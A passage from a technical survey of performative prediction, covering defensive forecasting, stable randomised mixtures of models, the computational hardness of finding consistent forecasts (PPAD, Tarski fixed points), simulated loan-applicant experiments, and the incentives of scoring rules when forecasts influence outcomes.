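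The test c = 1 is very easy to pass. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a rule that passes it by forecasting 1 if the event happened last time and 0 if it didn't. Over T issues, the average forecast then differs from the average outcome by at most 1/T. In the downward-step example, the chance of a bank run is 0.8 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.1 after a forecast of 0.5 or more. A newspaper that follows the rule prints 1 in about 47% of issues, and runs occur after about the same share of issues. But a run follows only 10% of the forecasts of 1 (a certain run) and 80% of the forecasts of 0 (no chance of a run).

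### Correcting past errors

Vovk and colleagues published a forecasting rule for stricter tests in 2005. For each candidate forecast p, the forecaster computes a total S(p) by adding up all past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to past cases that are similar to the present one under the tests.

- If S(1) is at least 0, print 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, print 0.
- Otherwise, S changes sign between 0 and 1, so find a p with S(p) = 0 by repeated halving.

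In all three cases (y − p)S(p) is at most 0 for every outcome y, so the new error cannot reinforce the accumulated ones. The accumulated errors on the |C| tests form a vector, and each round adds at most |C| to its squared length. After T rounds its length is at most √(|C|T), so the average error on any test is at most √(|C|/T).

The third case relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof did for a single number, but applies it to S, which the forecaster constructs, rather than to the response R. S is continuous in p whenever the tests are, so the tests must be continuous but the public's response need not be.

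Perdomo turns this sequence of forecasts into a single random forecaster. The forecaster follows the rule for n rounds with a real public, keeps a record of the n forecasting rules used along the way, and then picks one of them at random for each new case. The rule's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees every forecast before choosing the outcome, and a public that responds to forecasts is one such opponent. The recorded outcomes differ from their expected values only by chance, and these differences average out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

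√(|C|/n) + 4√((ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/n).

For 100 tests and a million rounds, this is about 0.021 with 95% probability.

The result covers any finite list of tests that are continuous in the forecast. These tests can jump as the features change, so tests of separate groups are allowed. For some large families, such as linear functions of the features and decision trees of limited depth, Perdomo gives bounds that grow much more slowly with the number of tests. The result does not cover the test for a forecast of exactly 0.5, because that test jumps at 0.5.

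### What replaces a fixed point

Suppose the newspaper chooses its forecast at random, printing 0.499 with probability 4/7 and 0.5 with probability 3/7. On the downward step, the average chance of a run is

(4/7) × 0.8 + (3/7) × 0.1 = 0.5,

and the average forecast is about 0.4994. Yet each forecast taken alone is badly wrong. The forecast 0.499 is too low by 0.301, and 0.5 is too high by 0.4.

For a test c that depends only on the forecast, the error of this mixture is about 0.17 × (c(0.499) − c(0.5)). If c is continuous, the newspaper can make the error arbitrarily small by moving the lower forecast closer to 0.5. If c instead tests whether the forecast is exactly 0.5, the error stays at about 0.17 however close the two forecasts are.

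A fixed point is a single forecast that equals its own outcome. When none exists, the forecaster can instead randomise over a group of forecasts, as close together as desired, whose average outcome equals their average value to within any chosen error. On a graph of the response, a vertical line from 0.1 to 0.8 joins the two sides of the jump, as in Perdomo's picture of a similar response. The line crosses the diagonal at 0.5, which is 4/7 of the way up, so the lower forecast gets a weight of 4/7. Kakutani's theorem shows that such a crossing exists for every response that stays between 0 and 1, once a vertical line fills each jump.

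The newspaper can use a deterministic rule instead of choosing at random. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) imagine someone who controls the weather and makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who alternates between 49.99% and 50.01% sees rain on half the days. Foster and Hart call a forecaster smoothly calibrated if the forecasts match the observed frequencies once nearby forecasts are pooled. They prove that a deterministic rule can achieve this against any opponent, even one who can predict every forecast.

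Ordinary calibration is impossible against the same opponent, because every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain why randomness does not help. A random forecast can guarantee ordinary calibration if the opponent knows the probability of each possible forecast but not which one is drawn. The guarantee fails if the opponent sees the drawn forecast, as newspaper readers always do. Therefore, no method can extend Perdomo's theorem to tests of exact values.

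### Stable mixtures

Perdomo's theorem assumes that predictions influence outcomes but not people's features. Farina and Perdomo drop this assumption. Their developer draws a model θ at random from a mixture μ, deploys it and observes data from D(θ), so people respond to the model drawn and not to the mixture. The mixture is stable to within α if no single model θ′ would have had an average loss more than α lower on the same data:

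E[loss of θ on D(θ)] ≤ E[loss of θ′ on D(θ)] + α for every θ′,

where E averages over the draw of θ.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which no single model is stable under squared error. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the outcome is 1 if the model is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. An even mix of 0.5 and 0.51 produces each outcome half the time and has an average loss of 0.255. The best single model on these data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.005. An even mix of 0 and 1 also produces each outcome half the time, and the average prediction of both mixtures matches the average outcome almost exactly. But the mix of 0 and 1 is far from stable, because it is wrong every time and has a loss of 1, against 0.25 for the best single model.

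Farina and Perdomo show that many ordinary learning methods produce stable mixtures. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. Suppose such a learner deploys θ₁, …, θ_T and sees one data point zₜ from each D(θₜ). The mixture that gives all T models equal weight is then stable to within regret/T, on average over the data.

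1. Fix a rival θ′. The mixture's loss minus the rival's loss is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected difference between the losses of θₜ and θ′ on D(θₜ).
2. Replace each expected difference by the actual difference on zₜ. The learner chose θₜ before zₜ was drawn from D(θₜ), so the replacement is correct on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. The actual differences add up to at most the regret. Dividing by T gives the result.

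Nothing in these steps depends on how D varies with the model.

Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method for squared error. In the example, this means deploying the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the deployed models are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, and their distribution approaches an even mix of 0.5 and points just above it. Retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret method, because its regret grows by 0.75 per round. For forecasts of a single probability with squared error, the theorem guarantees stability to within (1 + ln T)/T after T rounds, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound for gradient descent shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

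The proof also works for several forecasters who influence one another's data, however strongly, because each learner's regret bound holds whatever the others do. The forecasters must then draw a single round at random and all use their models from that round. If the public also reacts to earlier models, the learner's sequence of models still does about as well as any single model would have done on the same data.

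### Existence and the number of deployments

In their companion paper, Farina and Perdomo also give a proof that stable mixtures exist which does not involve following a learner. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a mixture and an opponent picks a rival model to beat it. If the opponent moves first, the player can copy the rival and tie. For convex losses, the order of play does not change the value of the game, by the minimax theorem, so for every α there is a mixture that no rival beats by more than α.

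There may be no exactly stable mixture. On the downward step, moving the two forecasts closer together always improves the mixture, but merging them gives a single forecast that is badly wrong. The loss must also be convex. Suppose the outcome always equals the model θ, and the loss is 1 minus the squared distance between model and outcome, so a greater distance gives a lower loss. Every mixture then has a loss of 1, but on the same outcomes at least one of the fixed models 0 and 1 has a loss at least 0.25 lower.

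A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo therefore look for a method that needs few deployments. After each deployment, the developer estimates the gradient of the loss at the deployed model, using the data that model brought about. Because the loss is convex, models on the side where it rises cannot beat the deployed model on those data. The developer rules them out and next deploys a model from inside the remaining region. Once the region is small enough, no other model beats every deployed model by more than a small margin, with each comparison made on the data the deployed model brought about. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some weighted mixture of the deployed models is one that no other model beats by more than that margin on average.

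When the forecast is a single number, this method amounts to repeated halving. On the downward step, the forecast 0.5 turns out too high, then 0.25 and 0.375 too low. The tenth forecast is about 0.499, and mixing it with 0.5 gives stability to within 0.0004. The guarantee for the average of all past outcomes reaches the same accuracy only after about 30,000 deployments, though each of the ten deployments used here must last long enough to measure the outcome.

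For a model with d parameters, the method needs about d log(1/α) deployments to reach error α, up to logarithmic factors, and mixes at most that many models. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas a method whose error is proportional to 1/√T after T deployments would need 10,000 times as many. Each deployment needs about 1/α² data points, or 1/α if the loss is strongly convex.

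Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better. When α is below a constant divided by d, any method that succeeds on every problem with probability at least 2/3 sometimes needs a number of deployments proportional to the smaller of 1/α² and d log(1/α). The proof rewrites a standard problem, minimising an unknown convex function, as performative prediction. Each deployment reveals the function's value and slope at one point, so known limits on how quickly a method can find the minimum also limit how few deployments it can use.

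### Averaging a mixture into one model

When outcomes respond weakly to forecasts, averaging the parameters of a suitable mixture gives a single stable model, but a mixture can be stable in the ordinary sense without being suitable. In an example from Farina and Perdomo, the outcome is two-thirds of the forecast, so the only consistent forecast is 0. Suppose the newspaper prints 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The mean squared error is 1/12, and the best single rival, 0.5, has the same error on these data, so the mixture is exactly stable. But its average forecast is 0.75 and its average outcome is 0.5, so it fails even the test c = 1. Printing 0.75 every time would also lead to an outcome of 0.5, so the averaged forecast is not stable.

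Stability is therefore weaker than multicalibration. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster who passes the test p − 1/2 and the test h(x) − 1/2 for each rival h is stable against those rivals.

The stricter condition that makes averaging work uses gradients. Let S(θ) now be the average gradient of the loss at θ on D(θ). The condition requires that, for every rival θ′,

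E[S(θ) · (θ − θ′)] ≤ α.

The few-deployment method produces mixtures that satisfy this, if each deployment collects enough data. Farina and Perdomo show that the averaged model is then stable to within

α + ½(εβ − γ)(V + W),

where ε, β and γ are the sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity from the retraining theorem. V is the mean squared distance between the mixture's models and their average. W is their mean squared distance from the model that retraining on the average's data would produce. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative, so the average is stable to within α. If the ratio is strictly below 1, the average is also close to the unique stable model. Above 1, the bound gets worse the more the models differ.

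No finite ε exists for the downward step, and averaging the forecasts fails. The newspaper's mixture averages about 0.4994, but if the newspaper prints that number every time, the chance of a run is 0.8.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

Perdomo warns that a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still predict almost as badly as possible. Suppose that

R(p) = p + 0.01 for p up to 0.5, and R(p) = p − 0.01 for p above 0.5.

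No single forecast is consistent, but an even mix of 0.5 and a forecast just above it passes every continuous test to within any chosen error. The event then happens about half the time while the forecast is always about 0.5, so the forecast explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, close to the 0.2501 of the worst single forecast, 0.49. A newspaper that always printed 0 or always printed 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would almost never or almost always happen, respectively.

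The mixture has nearly the highest performative risk, which is the expected loss on the data that a forecaster brings about. The tests cannot detect this because they compare forecasts only with the outcomes that followed, not with those that other forecasts would have caused. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Oesterheld and colleagues made a very similar point about single forecasts, which is that a perfect prediction can have an arbitrarily bad score.

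The problem depends on how the outcome responds to the forecast. In the example with outcomes 1 and 0, the stable mixture near 0.5 also has nearly the lowest possible risk.

### Do mixtures answer the original question?

Morgenstern's critics Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued that when responses are continuous, one can find, in the words of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, "a prediction that equals the outcome caused by the prediction". A randomised forecast does not provide such a prediction, because each number the newspaper prints is still wrong. Perdomo's conclusion that social events can always be predicted accurately is true of averages over many forecasts, which is a weaker result than a single correct prediction.

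A school district that scores thousands of students may care mainly about averages, since it can compare predicted and actual graduation rates across all of them. Averages matter much less for a single election, because the newspaper publishes only one randomly drawn forecast, without the others that would have balanced its error.

Foster and Hart argue that pooled accuracy is good enough for people who change their behaviour gradually as the forecast changes. But if everyone behaved this way, R would be continuous and a single consistent forecast would exist. The newspaper needs to randomise only when someone acts on a sharp cutoff, and pooled accuracy is least useful to that reader. A central bank that reads 0.499 and withholds its loans believes the chance of a run is just under one half, when it is 0.8. An investor who gradually sells shares in the bank as the forecast rises does better,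 because the errors cancel over many issues of the newspaper.

Some stronger guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the response. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study forecasts that list possible outcomes and should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on the data that a stable model brings about. If the Lipschitz constant L may be 1 or more, a method with a limited number of observations can guarantee this for every response that has a stable model only if it sometimes lists every possible outcome.

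The proof compares two publics. In one, the chance of a run is 0.001 above the forecast, up to a maximum of 0.999. In the other, it is 0.001 below the forecast, down to a minimum of 0.001. The only consistent forecasts are 0.999 for the first public and 0.001 for the second, so a list of outcomes that omits either "run" or "no run" is almost always wrong for one of them. Any fixed number of observations is too few to tell the publics apart reliably if the gap is small enough. Perdomo's theorem still holds, because a newspaper that always prints 0.5 is wrong by only 0.001 with either public and passes every test to within that error, without identifying the consistent forecast. When L is known to be below 1, the stronger guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much as L = 0.

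## The cost of finding a consistent forecast

The work needed to find a consistent forecast depends greatly on which theorem guarantees that one exists. Computer scientists often measure this work in evaluations. One evaluation means choosing a forecast p and learning R(p), either by publishing p or by calculating the public's response. They rate a method by the most evaluations it could need for any response function R that meets the theorem's assumptions.

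### A single forecast

If R is a contraction with Lipschitz constant L, each revision multiplies the distance to the consistent forecast by at most L. Reducing an error of 1 to δ therefore takes about

log(1/δ) / log(1/L)

evaluations. For an error of 0.001, this is 10 evaluations when L is 0.5 and 688 when L is 0.99. For an error of one millionth, it is 20 and 1,375. Greater accuracy is cheap, but the cost rises steeply as L approaches 1.

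An editor who forecasts a single number can avoid this problem by bisection, repeatedly halving the range and keeping the half on which R(p) − p changes sign. Ten evaluations are enough to find a consistent forecast to within 0.001 for any continuous response, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

Bisection also works for increasing responses that jump. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) describe the method for forecasts on a grid in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*. The editor evaluates the midpoint m. If R(m) is above m, the editor keeps only the forecasts from R(m) upward. Because R is increasing, these forecasts lead to outcomes of at least R(m), so R maps the remaining range to itself and has a fixed point there by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If R(m) is below m, the editor keeps only the forecasts up to R(m). Each evaluation discards at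 least half of the candidates, so nine evaluations reduce 1,000 values to one, and a tenth can confirm it.

In Granovetter's first crowd, every forecast below 100 rioters leads to one more rioter than forecast. Repeatedly revising a forecast of 0 takes 100 steps to reach the consistent forecast of 100. Bisection finds it in six evaluations, at 50, 76, 89, 95, 98 and 100.

### Checking that there is no other

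Bisection can find a consistent forecast without revealing whether there are others. In the running example, the chance of a bank run is 0.1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.8 from 0.5 upward. The editor evaluates 0.5 and then 0.9 and gets 0.8 both times, which leaves 0.8 as the only candidate between them. Because the editor never evaluates a forecast below 0.5, they don't discover that 0.1 is also consistent.

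Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, prove that ruling out a second fixed point can require evaluating the whole grid. Suppose the forecasts are the whole numbers from 0 to 999. R(0) = 0, and every other forecast x leads to x − 1, except that one unknown forecast may lead to itself. R is increasing with or without this exception, and evaluating any other forecast gives no clue to it. An editor who knows that 0 is consistent must therefore evaluate all 999 other forecasts to be sure that no other is. Choosing forecasts at random does not help much, because the editor must still evaluate about half the grid to have an even chance of finding the exception.

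When a forecast covers several quantities, the number of evaluations needed is proportional to the number of values summed over the quantities. A forecast for ten banks, with 1,000 values for each, takes about 10,000 evaluations.

The difficulty remains even when the formula for R is known. Dang and colleagues number all the ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the variables of a logical formula. They let R(x) = x if assignment x makes the logical formula true and R(x) = x − 1 otherwise, and add one fixed point below all the assignments. This added fixed point is the only one exactly when no assignment makes the logical formula true. Checking uniqueness is therefore at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, for which no fast general method is known. Etessami and colleagues use a similar map, with x + 1 in place of x − 1, to show that finding the least consistent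 forecast is just as hard, even though bisection quickly finds some consistent forecast.

In these examples, almost every forecast is wrong by one step of the grid. The check takes fewer evaluations when the errors are larger. If R is increasing and R(q) is below q, no forecast greater than R(q) and at most q is consistent. If, in addition, every forecast more than 0.05 above the known one is too high by at least 0.05, revising down from 1 rules them all out in at most 20 evaluations. If R is known only to be continuous, no number of evaluations is enough, because R could still touch the diagonal between two forecasts that the editor tried. For a contraction, no search is needed, because L being below 1 guarantees uniqueness.

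### Brouwer's theorem and PPAD

When a forecast is a single number, it can only be too high or too low, so a search can discard half of the remaining candidates at each step. Brouwer's theorem also guarantees a consistent forecast of several numbers, but it does not provide a way to halve the candidates, because such a forecast can be wrong in many directions.

One proof of the theorem does suggest a way to search. The possible forecasts of three parties' vote shares form a triangle, which we can cut into small triangles. We assign the parties the colours red, blue and green, and give each corner of a small triangle the colour of a party that has a positive forecast there and gets no more votes than forecast. We then start at the edge of the large triangle and follow a path that crosses only sides with one red and one blue corner. No small triangle has more than two such sides, so the path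 cannot branch. At least one such path ends inside the large triangle, and it can end there only in a small triangle with corners of all three colours. If the cuts are fine enough, no party there does noticeably better than its forecast. Since the shares add up to 1, all three forecasts are then nearly right. But the path may be extremely long, because cutting each side of the large triangle into a million pieces gives a trillion small triangles.

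PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", is the class of search problems whose solutions exist by an argument of this kind. The input contains rules for finding the next and previous positions on a path, and one position where a path starts. The task is to find any other position where a path starts or ends. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is also PPAD-complete.

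Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists many proofs that such an algorithm would contradict assumptions used in cryptography. Several of these assumptions concern how hard it is to solve large systems of equations with small random errors.

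### The change at ρ = 1

Let ρ be the ratio εβ/γ from the retraining theorem, which guarantees that retraining converges when ρ is below 1. When ρ is above 1, retraining can fail, but that alone does not rule out another fast method.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding a model that is stable to within α is PPAD-complete, even when ρ is at most 1 + α/0.0147 (about 1.07 for α = 0.001). No polynomial-time method therefore exists in general unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data depend on the parameters through an affine (straight-line) formula.

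The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters. When the response is linear and the parameters can take any value, linear algebra quickly finds a stable model. But if each of d parameters must lie between 0 and 1, a stable model may have each of them at 0, at 1 or in between. That gives 3ᵈ cases, or about 3.5 billion for 20 parameters.

To show that hardness begins so close to 1, Anagnostides and colleagues blend a hard map with the identity, the map that leaves every point unchanged. Let T be a continuous map whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

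G(x) = (1 − w)x + wT(x)

for a small fraction w. They construct a quadratic loss and a response for which retraining replaces x with G(x) and ρ equals the Lipschitz constant of the response. G has the same fixed points as T. If T has Lipschitz constant K, that of G is at most 1 + w(K − 1), so K = 3 and w = 0.01 give at most 1.02.

The blend also shrinks errors, because G(x) − x = w(T(x) − x). If w is 0.01, a developer who wants a point that T moves by at most 0.01 must find one that G moves by at most 0.0001. The threshold for hardness is therefore closer to 1 when more accuracy is required.

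Fast methods exist for ρ slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas that works when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to α, and takes time polynomial in 1/α. The hardness result also starts at an excess proportional to α, so the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor. Their own algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy, which is much faster when α is tiny, but ρ can exceed 1 only by an amount of the order of α⁴, or about 0.0001 for α = 0.1. It uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the candidates in an ellipsoid, cuts it through the centre and encloses the remaining part in a smaller ellipsoid.

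The PPAD-completeness result applies to developers who have a formula for the response. A developer who can only try models and see what retraining would produce faces a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption. Hirsch and colleagues showed in 1989 that the number of evaluations needed to find an approximate fixed point of a continuous map in d dimensions can grow roughly as (1/α)ᵈ⁻². In 12 dimensions, halving α multiplies this number by about a thousand. Evaluating the blend G gives exactly the same information as evaluating T, so Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with d even when ρ is just above 1.

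These limits apply to single stable models. Farina and Perdomo point out that random mixtures avoid them.

### Contractions under other distances

The ellipsoid method relies on Euclidean distance, but forecasters may prefer to measure the distance between two sets of forecasts by the largest difference in any one entry. Anagnostides and colleagues show that retraining still converges under such distances if the corresponding ratio ρ is below 1, but the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

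If the retraining map is only guaranteed to bring every pair of models closer together under the largest-difference distance, finding a stable model to high accuracy is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game. In such a game, a token moves through a network. At some positions one player chooses the next move, at others an opponent does, and at the rest the move is random. The value of a position is the probability that the token reaches a goal if both players choose well. It equals the largest value among the next positions if the player moves, the smallest if the opponent moves, and the average if the move is random. The list of values is therefore a fixed point of the map that applies this rule to every position.

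*Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in October 2026 that these games still had no known polynomial-time algorithm. The obstacle is computation, not a lack of information about the response. *The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) explains that some evaluation always removes a large share of the points that could still be the fixed point of a contraction, so the number of evaluations is polynomial in the number of quantities and digits. But working out which point to evaluate next may take a very long time, and a method that does everything in polynomial time is known only for Euclidean distance.

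### Increasing responses to several forecasts

Suppose a newspaper forecasts k quantities, each on a grid of N values, and raising a forecast never lowers any outcome. If the editor starts with every forecast at its lowest value and applies R repeatedly, she reaches a fixed point in at most k(N − 1) steps. Dang and colleagues instead use nested bisection, which takes about (log₂ N)ᵏ evaluations of R. The editor sets the last forecast to its midpoint and finds consistent values for the others. If the last outcome is then above its forecast, she discards all lower values for that forecast, and if it is below, she discards all higher ones.

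When each quantity can take 1,000 values, nested bisection needs about 100 evaluations for two quantities, while starting from the lowest values needs up to 1,998. For four quantities, nested bisection needs about 10,000 evaluations, and starting from the lowest values needs up to 3,996.

Etessami and colleagues proved that any method, even a randomized one, needs at least about (log N)² evaluations for two quantities. They use a map with two paths, one rising from the bottom corner of the grid and one falling from the top corner, which meet at the only fixed point. Every point off the paths moves diagonally towards them. Evaluating such a point reveals which side of it the paths are on, but not how far along them the fixed point is. To learn that, a forecaster must find about log N points on the paths, and finding each one takes about log N evaluations. Brânzei, Phillips and Recker extended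 this construction to k quantities in *Tarski Lower Bounds from Multi-Dimensional Herringbones* (2025) and raised the bound by a factor of roughly k.

Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani showed in 2022 that (log N)² is enough for three quantities, apart from a constant factor, although it had seemed possible that each additional quantity would add another factor of log N. Chen and Li lowered the general upper bound in *Improved Upper Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2022). In March 2026, *The Mystery Deepens* extended the (log N)² bound to four quantities, which raised the possibility that it is enough for any fixed number.

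Several papers ruled this out in October 2026. Chen and colleagues proved that the exponent of log N must grow in proportion to log k, and that growth at this rate is also enough. Their method needs at most a constant times

5ᵏ (log N)^⌈log₂ k⌉

evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding up. Independently, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, showed that nine quantities can require (log N)³. Their construction hides an ordinary bisection inside many smaller problems. Each comparison in the bisection becomes visible only at the fixed point of one smaller problem, so the costs multiply. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, reduced nine to six for methods without randomness.

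The table gives the exponent of log N in each bound.

| Bound | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 10 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, 2020 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Chen and Li, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| *The Mystery Deepens*, March 2026 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
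| Proven minimum, October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a quantity cannot make the problem easier, so for methods that use no randomness, the exponent is exactly 3 for every k from 6 to 10. The smallest case these bounds leave open is k = 5, where the exponent is between 2 and 3.

A forecaster with a formula for R might do better than these bounds by studying the formula. Etessami and colleagues showed that the problem then belongs to PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. In November 2026, Batziou and colleagues proved that it has no polynomial-time algorithm if any one of several sets of cryptographic assumptions holds. Under the strongest of these, the running time is at least the formula's length M raised to a power that grows roughly in proportion to log M. They also derive a similar result from a conjecture about how long it takes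 to find the end of a path, which they state cautiously because the exponential time hypothesis, a related conjecture about logical formulas, had recently turned out to be false.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A consistent forecast can be hard to find only when it covers several quantities that influence one another, and the hardness proofs link those quantities through elaborate constructions. Suppose 20 banks can be listed so that each bank's chance of a run depends only on its own forecast and those of banks earlier in the list. If each chance increases with those forecasts, the editor can work through the list by bisection. On a grid of 1,000 values, this takes about ten evaluations per bank, or about 200 in total.

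A particular problem can be easy even when the ratio ρ is above 1. The central bank that lends more as the published chance of a run rises produces a slope of −1.5, yet moving halfway towards each outcome quickly reaches the consistent forecast. The hardness result rules out only a fast method that works for every response with such a ratio. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in the usual version of strategic classification, where people change their features at a cost to get a better decision. They suspect that its special structure may make the problem easier.

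The general bounds can also be misleading when choosing a method. For ten quantities, the factor 5ᵏ in the newest upper bound is about 9.8 million. But if each quantity has 1,000 values, applying R repeatedly from the bottom takes at most 9,990 steps.

In other ways, ordinary cases can be harder than these counts suggest, because the counts assume that each evaluation returns R(p) exactly. A newspaper sees only whether a run happened after each forecast. To tell whether a forecast near 0.5 is too high or too low, it needs about a dozen observations if the error is 0.3, but about 10,000 if the error is 0.01. Ten evaluations could therefore take many thousands of issues, and depositors may change how they respond during that time.

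## Simulations and laboratory experiments

When researchers design how outcomes respond to predictions, they know where the fixed points are and can test whether learners find them. In several such studies, the response function R is a contraction, so repeatedly replacing the forecast with the outcome it produces would converge to the only fixed point. Learners who follow another rule may not reach it. A forecaster who knows R and is rewarded for accuracy often has a reason to publish a different forecast, and people's price predictions can oscillate around the fixed point throughout the experiment.

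### Simulated loan applicants

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on a public dataset of borrowers from the data-science website Kaggle. They kept 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. To predict default from ten features, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Simulated applicants could change three features: their use of existing credit lines and their numbers of open credit lines and real-estate loans. The other features, such as age, stayed fixed.

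Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but paid a cost that grew with the square of any change. If the model gives a feature the weight θ, an applicant whose true value is x chooses the value x′ that maximizes

−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε),

which is x′ = x − εθ. The constant ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map, because two models whose weights differ by s move the same applicant to points that are εs apart. With ε = 0.01, a feature with a weight of 0.1 moves by a thousandth of a standard deviation. With ε = 80, it moves by eight. These changes had no effect on whether the applicant defaulted.

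Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. The retraining theorem guarantees convergence if ε is below γ/β, which was at most about 0.027 here. Of the values tried, only 0.01 met this condition. The guarantee for retraining by single gradient steps has a stricter limit, which none of the values met. This method still converged for small ε, though more slowly, so meeting the limit is not necessary for convergence. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining ended near the performatively optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

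Khorsandi and colleagues later used the same Kaggle data with a neural network and a different response to the predictions. The bank rejects applicants with a probability that rises linearly with their predicted risk, and the simulation redraws each rejected applicant's changeable features from the original population. They compared retraining on the latest dataset with retraining on an average of the last two datasets, the last four, the latest half or all of them. They ran each method 500 times and averaged the results.

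The experiments measured progress by how much a model's loss changed once people had responded to it. This change is zero for a stable model. Adding one older dataset to the latest one cut the change by almost half, especially in the early rounds, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer histories helped further, but the latest half of the data worked about as well as all of it. Time per round and memory grow in proportion to the number of datasets, so a developer may prefer a short history.

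Both simulations have a smooth response by design, so neither tests whether retraining would converge if the bank rejected everyone above a fixed predicted risk.

### Forecasters who know their influence

Retraining takes the latest data as given, but a forecaster who knows R can consider what each possible forecast would cause. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what such a forecaster would report to earn the highest expected score.

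A scoring rule assigns a forecast a score that depends on the outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, such as one based on squared error, only the true probability maximizes the expected score, if the forecast does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The negative of this score is a common loss for training language models.

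Suppose the chance of a bank run is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a contraction whose only consistent forecast is 0.4. The expected squared error of a forecast p is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The expected squared error is 0.24 for the consistent forecast of 40% but only 0.2 for a forecast of 0. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing that a run is impossible, despite knowing that the chance of one is then 20%. The announcement calms depositors, and a run with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

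The same two incentives appear in a general formula. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when p is the true probability, and let g be the slope of G. A scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex and the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q equals

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

When the forecast influences the outcome, q is R(p). At the best forecast between 0 and 1, the derivative of the score is zero, which gives

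p − R(p) = R′(p) g(p)/g′(p),

where R′ and g′ are the slopes of R and g. For squared error, the right side is R′(p)(p − 1/2). If R is increasing, the forecaster exaggerates by reporting too high a figure above 1/2 and too low a figure below it. If a higher forecast lowers the outcome, the best report is closer to 1/2 than the truth.

The biased coin of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues follows this formula. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, where X is 1 or −1, and the average squared error after deployment is

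1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, this is lowest at θ = 0.4, above the stable value of 0.267. When X is 1, the optimal model predicts 0.9, which is too high by 0.1. This error equals the slope, 0.25, times the prediction's distance from 1/2. Without feedback, both methods would choose θ = 0.2, so feedback raises θ by a third under retraining and doubles it under optimization.

### Why a contraction is not enough

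Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem for all contractions. Choose any forecast p* strictly between 0 and 1, and let

R(p) = (1 − w)p + wp*

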